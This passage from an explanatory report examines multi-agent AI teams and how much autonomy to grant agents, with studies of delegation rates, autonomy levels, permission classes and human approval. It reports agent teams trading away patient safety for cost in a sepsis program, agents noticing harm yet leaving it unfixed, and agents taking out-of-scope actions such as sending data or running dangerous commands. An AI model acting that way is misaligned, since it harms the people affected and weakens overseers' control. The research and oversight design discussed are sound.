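Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the software and command-line tasks, but the evidence for it is weaker than they suggest. In their statistical model, the direct effect of adding agents is not clearly different from zero. The estimated decline in benefit as the single agent improves is also no longer statistically significant once they allow for having only six benchmarks. On the office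 tasks, where a single agent succeeded 63% of the time, decentralized teams still did slightly better.

### Newer results

In July, OpenAI released a setting called "ultra", in which four agents work in parallel by default. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) compares it with one agent:

| Benchmark | One agent | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 90.4% | 92.2% |
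| SEC-Bench Pro (software vulnerabilities) | 71.2% | 74.3% |

The single agent had little room to improve, so the gains look small. Four agents had about 28% fewer failures than one on Terminal-Bench, 19% fewer on BrowseComp and 11% fewer on SEC-Bench Pro. All three single-agent scores are far above 45%, so these gains are evidence against a fixed threshold at that level. OpenAI also plotted results for 16 agents on BrowseComp and SEC-Bench Pro, and reports that adding parallel agents gave better results in less time.

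OpenAI acknowledges that ultra uses more tokens, so the comparison does not control for token use. Four separate attempts by one agent, with a good way of choosing between them, might have done as well. The time saved is probably the stronger argument for ultra, although OpenAI estimated the times by simulation instead of measuring them in ordinary use.

Li, Li and Huang found larger gains on 20 long programming tasks. AutoSwarm raised the share of runs that passed every test by 10 to 15 percentage points for each of three models. Each model ran each task twice, so 15 points is six runs out of 40. AutoSwarm runs several copies of the agent it is compared with, so extra attempts may explain part of this gain too.

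They also reran the four team structures on Plancraft with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which makes it possible to compare the two studies:

| Structure | Kim and colleagues | Li, Li and Huang |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 57% | 61% |
| Independent | 17% | 70% |
| Decentralized | 33% | 39% |
| Centralized | 28% | 49% |
| Hybrid | 35% | 52% |

Independent teams went from worst to best. The newer model may explain some of this, but the set-ups also differed. Kim's independent agents each had a small share of a fixed budget, and software joined their answers without comparing them. In the newer study, the agents worked in a shared environment with no joining step, and the researchers held the model and its reasoning effort constant but not the total budget. In both studies, every structure that relied on discussion or a lead agent did worse than one agent. OpenAI's ultra setting also solved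 two fewer problems than a single agent. Sequential planning still seems a poor task to divide, unless the team has something like AutoSwarm's reviews.

### Delegating too little and too much

A lead agent can fail to use its team, or use it when there is no need. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MS-Eval*, measure both. They took 166 office and research tasks and judged in advance that 89 of them warranted subagents and 77 didn't. Then they calculated:

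under-delegation rate = tasks that warranted subagents but got none ÷ all tasks that warranted them

over-delegation rate = tasks that got subagents unnecessarily ÷ all tasks that didn't warrant them

The table gives these rates for four models. The last two columns, calculated from the study's scores, compare the team with a single agent on tasks where the lead agent delegated. The cost column covers only tasks the team completed.

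| Model | Under-delegation | Over-delegation | Success, relative to one agent | Cost, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 94% | 0.74 times | 2.6 times |
| GLM-5.3 | 9% | 65% | 1.03 times | 1.5 times |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39% | 30% | 0.85 times | 1.9 times |
| Kimi-K3 | 51% | 17% | 1.29 times | 0.96 times |

GPT-5.6 Sol used subagents on nearly every task and did worse than it would have alone, at well over twice the cost. Kimi-K3 missed half of its opportunities to delegate, yet it was the only one of eight models to improve on all three of success, number of steps and cost. Delegating too little therefore seems less harmful than delegating too much, at least on these tasks.

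The rates also depend on what the researchers consider a good plan. When Ding and colleagues gave one model the plans they considered ideal, both rates fell to about 2% or less. The model then needed about 13% fewer steps than a single agent, but it succeeded no more often and cost more than three times as much. In this benchmark, a task "warrants" subagents if they should save time or keep the lead agent's memory uncluttered. An analyst may not think those benefits justify tripling the cost.

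A finer measure compares the subagents the lead agent started with those it should have started. Suppose the ideal plan for the sales report has four subagents, one per region, and the lead agent starts six, of which three match the plan. Its precision is 3/6, or 50%, and its recall is 3/4, or 75%. Low precision means wasted work, and low recall means the lead agent did some of the reading itself or left it undone.

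Ding and colleagues then looked at every case where the team set-up did better or worse than a single agent. In 305 of the 625 better cases and 254 of the 703 worse ones, the lead agent had used no subagents. They suggest that the instructions for leading a team sometimes prompt a better solution by one agent. Ordinary variation between runs is another likely explanation. About 42% of the differences therefore involved no teamwork, so a tester should record whether the team actually formed and run each task several times.

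### The cost of communication

Kim and colleagues measure the cost of coordination in turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response:

overhead = (team's turns − single agent's turns) ÷ single agent's turns

A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a centralized team took 27.7, an overhead of 285%. The overhead for hybrid teams was 515%. Success rose with the number of messages per turn up to about 0.4, then levelled off. In a separate test with up to nine agents, an older Google model did best with seven, while a stronger one peaked with fewer agents in decentralized teams.

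For the sales report, the tester should record how many messages the agents sent, how many tokens they used on them and how long they spent waiting. The tester should also check whether the messages contained anything useful. If four subagents each send a page of commentary and the lead agent uses only the totals, shorter messages would probably do.

### Tracing a failure to an agent

Suppose the finance team receives a report with West's sales in euros. The West subagent left out the currency, the lead agent didn't ask for it, and the checker didn't open the file. Any of the three could have prevented the mistake, so blaming the West subagent alone would overlook two other ways to improve the team.

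A tester can separate these causes by replaying the run, as in tests of a single agent. The tester restarts the team from the moment of the handover and adds the word "euros". If the report usually comes out right, the missing word was enough to cause the failure. The tester can then restore the original message and give the checker access to West's file. If that also produces a correct report, a better checker would have been enough to prevent the failure. Replaying the run this way requires a separate record for each agent, and a log of who sent each message and which version of a file each agent read.

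Ding and colleagues found that when a team failed a task that a single agent completed, a subagent's mistake had spread to the final result in more than half of the cases. A tester can measure how far errors spread by planting them in advance, as in the test of the checker. If the tester plants ten wrong regional totals and six reach the finance team, the lead agent and checker together stopped 40% of the errors.

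### Why capable agents can make a careless team

A team can also do badly when every agent does its own part properly. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked one agent, and separately a team of nine, to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers who couldn't message one another. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. On the test patients, catching that many cases costs at least $1,445 a patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

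The teams gave up much more safety than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team, and with Claude Opus 4.7 it was 36 points lower. Two less capable models had gaps of only one and five points. On a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict a team's behavior from the model's ability or from its team's results on another task.

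To find the cause, an AI reader checked every agent's record for whether any agent had tested the whole program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did all of these less often. Some noticed the harm but did not fix it because it lay outside their part of the program. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when it happens among people. On the sepsis task, differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The link was much weaker for the recommender.

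Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. In the best remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and made one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any file. Having a safety lead made the team test and fix more. The document didn't increase testing or fixing, but it seems to have made the agents more cautious in their own parts.

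The researchers tested only Claude models and chose tasks on which earlier work had already found a gap, so the gaps may be larger than usual. The teams made a different choice from the one the same model made alone, but they weren't disobeying anyone, since a cheaper program came closer to the cost target.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied a looser kind of team, in which each agent works for a different person and all of them need something scarce. They compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone. With Claude Opus 5, the results were:

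| What the agents shared | One coordinator | One agent per person | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| A budget of AI tokens for research jobs | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| A queue for adding changes to software | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | Telling the agents the order of priority |
| A clinic's calendar | 84% of patients handled correctly | 71% | Firm instructions to book urgent patients the same day |

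Diffusion of responsibility was clearest in the token budget, where the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to 16. Communication didn't always help. At the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better when they couldn't message one another (81% versus 70%).

In another test, agents filled a shared food order or booked a trip, and one person had a particular request, such as paying more than an even share. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but the message had reached its working memory before it placed the order in only about half to two-thirds of cases. Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference, but software that blocked the order until the agent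 had read its messages helped. In reruns of failed Opus 5 cases, 73% honoured the request with the block and 46% without it, so the block explains only part of the 73%.

Agents can also fail together because they are too alike. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with identical instructions chose between two services, A and B. After seeing evidence that A was working again, all nine chose A in all 24 trials with one model. A could complete only six jobs, and B went unused. Each agent made a reasonable choice given the evidence, but eight jobs would have succeeded if some agents had chosen B.

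The remedy for the sales team would be to make one agent responsible for the whole report, with access to all four regional folders and authority to correct any figure. Software should hold the email until that agent has read every message from the subagents. The company can then run this team and a single agent on the same past quarters, with the same script and total budget, to see whether the extra agents are worth using.

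## Deciding how much to delegate

Suppose that in the company's tests, a single sales agent prepared a correct report for 75% of past quarters. The analyst still has to decide whether to give it the next quarter's report and how closely to watch it. The completion rate isn't enough to decide either, because it doesn't measure how much harm a failure would do or how likely anyone is to notice one.

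### The break-even success rate

Suppose a full report, with commentary, takes a person four hours. Briefing the agent and reviewing its work take 0.75 hours. If the analyst catches every failure in review and then redoes the report herself, the expected time with the agent is:

expected hours = 0.75 + (1 − p) × 4

Here p is the agent's success rate. Delegation saves time when the result is below four hours, which happens when p is above 0.75 ÷ 4, or about 19%. An agent that fails three times out of four would still save her a little time on average.

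Now suppose she misses one failure in five, and each miss costs the company 40 hours of corrections and revised forecasts. The average failure then costs 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 40 = 11.2 hours, and the agent has to succeed 71% of the time to break even. The requirement rises quickly as her reviews get worse:

| Share of failures the analyst catches | Average cost of a failure | Break-even success rate |
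|---|---|---|
| All | 4 hours | 19% |
| Four in five | 11.2 hours | 71% |
| Half | 22 hours | 85% |
| None | 40 hours | 92% |

The agent with the 75% completion rate is therefore worth using if she catches four failures in five, but not if she catches half. The time lost to a missed failure matters as much. If a miss loses her 10 hours instead of 40, the break-even completion rate when she catches four in five falls from 71% to 38%. The time spent checking also matters, because if she had to reopen every file to check the report, briefing and review might take 3.75 hours, and the agent would have to succeed 94% of the time to be worth using, even if she caught every failure.

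The same arithmetic shows when she could stop reviewing. Suppose the review takes half an hour. It cuts the average time lost to a failure from 40 hours to 11.2, so it saves time overall unless the agent fails in fewer than about 1.7% of quarters. An agent worth using at a 71% completion rate with a review needs a rate of about 98% without one, and it would take about 170 tests without a failure to support that figure. The completion rate a company needs for each level of delegation therefore depends on the reviewer, the checks and the damage a failure would do.

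Hours are also a poor measure of some harms. If the agent pastes unpublished revenue figures into an outside website, the leak may not take up anyone's time, but the company would still want to prevent it. It therefore has to decide what the agent is allowed to do, whatever the agent's success rate.

### What the agent can do and what it may do

Zheng and colleagues, who let an agent's capability cap the autonomy a company may allow it, divide both into five levels. Capability runs from C1 to C5. At C3 an agent can complete tasks that people define, like a junior operator, and at C4 it can plan and finish an open-ended job from a goal. The sales agent would be about C4. Allowed autonomy runs from A1 to A5:

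| Allowed autonomy | The person's part | In the sales report |
|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Does the task and calls on the agent for single steps | The agent totals one file when the analyst asks |
| A2, "instructions on" | Takes the agent's advice but carries out every action | The agent suggests which East file is final, and she writes and sends the report |
| A3, "eyes on" | Supervises, and can approve or reverse actions | The agent prepares the report and waits for approval to email it |
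| A4, "mind on" | Sets goals and limits beforehand and handles exceptions | The agent sends the report itself |
| A5, "mind off" | Sets policy | The agent runs the company's sales reporting |

The company starts at the highest level the agent's capability permits and moves down until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the application needs a redesign.

ExxonMobil has deployed two systems one level below their caps. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of C4 but runs at A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other systems that use the data. The other helps engineers work through about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but may only advise, at A2. The first system runs at a higher level because people can check its repairs against a reliable source and undo bad ones. The second system's readings of field reports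 are hard to confirm, and a wrong equipment size can't be undone once the equipment is down a well.

The framework also rates a team as a whole. Each subagent in the data system is only C3, but together they find a gap, diagnose its cause and repair it, which makes the system C4. A company that rated each member of its sales team separately could delegate more to the team than it intended.

A weakness of the capability levels is that they describe kinds of ability without measuring how often an agent succeeds. An agent that gets 95% of reports right and one that gets 40% right could both be C4. The company therefore has to consider test results when it answers the question about risk, where it can combine the success rate with how serious a failure would be and the chance of catching it.

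### The evidence for a higher level

Zhu and Cai propose a rule for that step, which they call justified delegation: give an agent more scope only where evidence supports five conditions. For the sales report, the company might test them like this:

- Provenance. The analyst can trace every figure in the report to a file and its version.
- Bounded authority. The software blocks the agent from folders and recipients outside the task, and doesn't rely on instructions alone.
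- Failure detection. When a tester plants a wrong total, somebody or something catches it before the email goes out.
- Safe recovery. If a run stops halfway, the regional files are intact and a restart doesn't send a second email.
- Calibrated human control. The analyst's attention goes to the steps where the agent tends to fail, and she can still correct them.

Zhu and Cai call this a heuristic, not a certified score, so it has no pass mark. They based it on a review of agent research up to August 2026, which found better evidence that agents had gained new ways to act than that anyone could check and undo those actions. They also warn that having a takeover button available does not prove that control is effective.

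Feng and colleagues propose a more formal method, an autonomy certificate that would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools, prompts and environment. To get one, a developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The outside body, which could be a government institute, a non-profit such as METR or a company, would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate.

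A developer's case for certifying an agent at a given level needs evidence beyond the standby-user test, which finds only the least help the agent needs. A sales agent might need a consultant to get 80% of its reports right, which puts it at level 3, but never ask for help when it works alone. To certify it at level 3, the developer would have to show that it stops and consults the analyst when it should. The tests would need to include quarters with conflicting files or a missing week of data, and check that the agent sent no report before the analyst answered.

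A certificate also doesn't show whether the person gives a good answer or the agent does good work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), covers more of this. Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. The draft defines a "profile" as a claim that one deployed agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated kinds of action and under stated controls. The claim applies to the agent as the company has set it up, so a vendor's test results can't replace it.

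Each of the four parts gets a grade for the evidence behind it. At Level 1 the company has only compiled its documents and settings, at Level 2 it has tested the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3 an independent assessor has run the tests. The whole profile gets the lowest of the four grades. If an outside assessor had tested the sales agent's file permissions but only a policy document supported the claim that the analyst reviews every report, the profile would be Level 1. This rule stops a company from using strong evidence about file permissions to make up for weak evidence about the analyst.

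### Permissions for each kind of action

A single level for the whole job is often too crude, because the sales agent does some things that anyone can undo and others that nobody can. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, mainly by reversibility, from reading a file to creating other agents. Every profile lists the classes the agent may use and those it may not. Applied to the sales agent, with permissions that seem reasonable for it, the scheme looks like this:

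| Action | How easily someone can undo it | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Read the four regional folders | Nothing to undo | Allow |
| Calculate totals and draft the report | Fully | Allow |
| Email the report to the finance team | Partly, with a correction | Ask |
| Send anything outside the company | With difficulty | Never |
| Change who can open the folders | Not reliably, and it may enable further harm | Never |
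| Start subagents | Depends on what they do | Allow, with read access to one folder each |

On this view, an agent that reads files all night with no supervision is less risky than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval. Hsu and colleagues add that reading can still be risky when the data is sensitive. Reading the payroll folder leaves nothing to undo, but the agent could later leak what it read.

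Software practitioners set similar limits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use coding agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 69% were less willing to let an agent delete files. About 62% would never grant access to sensitive data, 59% to email or other personal information, and 56% to administrator privileges.

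The sales agent needs both sensitive data and email, so a majority of these practitioners might refuse to let it do the job. Giving it a tool that sends one file to one fixed list, instead of access to the analyst's mailbox, could make it acceptable. If the tool also held each message for an hour before delivery, the analyst could cancel a bad report. That would make the action more reversible, so there would be less reason to ask her every time.

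### How much people delegate in practice

The best-known evidence on everyday use is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026. It covers Claude Code, which by default asked users to approve each action. New users switched to fully automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of the agent's work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

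Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but some users may have found the setting they wanted, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which give them more reason to interrupt. The figures don't show whether users caught more mistakes.

The longest stretches of unattended work grew too. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The rise was smooth even when new models came out, so Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

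Later data from outside Anthropic show a similar pattern. In *SWE-chat*, an April 2026 study of real users' sessions with coding agents, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. The two studies sampled different users, so the increase from 45 to 55 minutes doesn't establish a trend. *SWE-chat* compares the 55 minutes with METR's 12-hour time horizon for the same agent, which exaggerates the gap because METR measures time horizons in human working time.

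Claude asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns in *SWE-chat*, whether users wrote code alongside it or left all the coding to it. Most of the supervision therefore came from users, who interrupted Claude or, more often, corrected it after it had finished.

Outside programming, how much people want to delegate depends on the task. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each rated nine scenarios, one from each area of life, such as travel, personal finance and health. They wanted to delegate the most in communication and travel, and the least in mental health, physical health and professional work. People who trusted the agent or expected to save money wanted more automation, and those who feared that life would become less fulfilling wanted less. Privacy worries made no clear difference once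 the researchers controlled for the other factors.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want agents to do much of the work while they keep some involvement, oversight or final authority. Their evidence is stronger for involvement than for authority. When respondents described in their own words how the agent should do a task, 66% asked for help or collaboration and 48% asked it to carry out the task. Only 9% explicitly asked to review the work, make a choice or have the final decision. Some of the others may have taken their final say for granted, and all respondents were imagining an agent rather than using one. A company shouldn't assume that an employee who says "help me with the report" has thought about who approves it.

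Ma and colleagues found more definite limits among people who actually ran an agent. One OpenClaw user's single rule for outgoing messages was that nothing went out without a human. Ma and colleagues call this a gate, which a user sets once and which holds without anyone watching. They contrast it with a request, which the user has to answer while the agent is working. People complained about requests when the agent asked again about steps they had already authorised, or when the question appeared where they couldn't answer it.

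### Testing whether approval is real oversight

An approval step makes delegation safer only if the person who approves would notice a problem. Hsu and colleagues build this into their definition of autonomy. In their second tier, T2, a person approves every material action and can see exactly what it will affect. In T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain. If an agent is configured as T2 but its records show that people approve reflexively, it counts as T3.

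To tell careful approval from careless approval, they suggest looking at how long people take to approve, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen shows them what the action will change. Each kind of evidence has an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one. An analyst who approves 97% of reports may be careless, or she may have an agent that is right 97% of the time. Approval after four seconds is stronger evidence of carelessness, since nobody can check four regional totals that quickly.

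Planting errors is a more direct test. From time to time, a tester replaces the agent's proposal with one that is materially wrong, and the software blocks the action whatever the reviewer decides. For the sales report, the tester could leave West in euros or use the uncorrected East file, and count how many of these reports the analyst stops. The share she catches is the figure needed for the break-even calculation. Measuring it well takes a fair number of planted errors. If she catches eight out of ten, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, which puts the break-even success rate between 86% and 34%, respectively.

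*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which Anthropic published in August, reports a test like this on coding. Anthropic's testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after more than 50 prompts. A classifier, a separate model that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic made it the standard reviewer on most of its subscription plans that month. A company choosing such a reviewer should also check how often it blocks harmless commands, since one that blocked everything would catch every dangerous one.

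With a reviewer who caught 17% of the sales agent's failures, the agent would need to succeed about 90% of the time, almost as often as with no review. But the analyst approves one report a quarter rather than 50 commands in an afternoon, and may well be more careful. Anthropic's data point that way, since users approved 97% of prompts for single actions but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed. Plans may need changing more often, but they also come up less often and are easier to judge than a single command.

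Human approval did better in an experiment with less technical users. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on an AI reviewer, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information.

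The people who set rules blocked the fewest out-of-scope actions. They stopped about 40% of the seven, which was 20 percentage points less than the people who approved each action and 14.5 points less than the AI reviewer. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent those decisions back to them during the day. People approved 133 of the 148 out-of-scope actions that went through, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted setup time.

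A rule therefore doesn't help much if it only postpones the decision. If the sales agent's rule is "ask before sending anything outside the company", the outcome still depends on how carefully the analyst reads the approval prompt, whereas "never send anything outside the company" makes the decision in advance.

### Should approval rules be tighter?

One reason to require approval is that people notice things nobody wrote a rule for, such as the agent using an outside currency website. In Yan's experiment, requiring approval for every action blocked more overreach than setting rules, and the agent still completed nearly all of its assigned work. *SWE-chat* reports that when users left all of the coding to the agent, the code changes introduced security weaknesses at 3.8 times the rate of changes people wrote alone and 3.2 times the rate of joint work. Users may have chosen to work that way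 on projects where security mattered less, so lack of supervision might not explain the whole difference.

Anthropic argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action. It says they would slow people down without improving safety, since experienced users already supervise more efficiently. Its test of dangerous commands supports the safety claim. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 34% of practitioners admitted becoming less careful with permission requests over time, and 21% approved them by default. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. Prompts also burden users when nothing goes wrong. Only 29% of the OpenClaw posts about the work of supervising the agent described the user's values as met.

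Anthropic earns money when people use its agents more, so it has a financial interest in opposing approval rules. Its alternatives also have drawbacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which isolates the agent's tools so that they can't do damage, as safe but laborious to maintain because someone has to configure each new ability.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because most of the evidence against approval comes from people who face dozens of prompts about small actions. That evidence is a good reason not to require approval for every action, but a weak reason to drop it for the few actions that a company can't undo. A sensible rule would let the sales agent read and calculate without approval and require approval only for sending the email. Hsu and colleagues suggest forcing reviewers to engage at points of known danger. For example,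 the software could make the analyst type in West's total in dollars before the send button works, which would take her a minute and catch the error she is most likely to miss.

### When to lower the level

All three schemes treat permission as temporary. Under Feng and colleagues' proposal, a change to the agent's tools or environment can invalidate its certificate. The developer then has to apply again, though approval could be quick for a minor update. Hsu and colleagues list changes that would ordinarily void a profile. For the sales agent, these would include a new setting, such as a fifth office that reports in yen; a more consequential kind of action, such as emailing customers; the loss of an important control, such as a working script for checking totals; and a new model that could behave differently, such as one installed by an automatic update.

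A profile also stops being valid if the agent acts outside the profile's stated limits, so a single attempt to open the payroll folder should be enough to suspend the profile. One wrong total is weak evidence that the agent has got worse, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 34% chance of failing at least once in four quarters. After a wrong total, the company should rerun the saved quarters before deciding whether to suspend the profile.

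A company can lower the level without reassessing what the agent can do. Zheng and colleagues designed their framework so that a company can move its data system from A3 to A2 if conditions change, and return it to A3 once it has better ways to undo mistakes. At A2, the system would still find the gaps and recommend repairs, but people would carry out the repairs.

If the level is being lowered because the analyst has stopped reading what she approves, more approvals would probably make things worse. She could instead take back part of the work, such as converting West's figures herself and comparing her total with the agent's before the report goes out.
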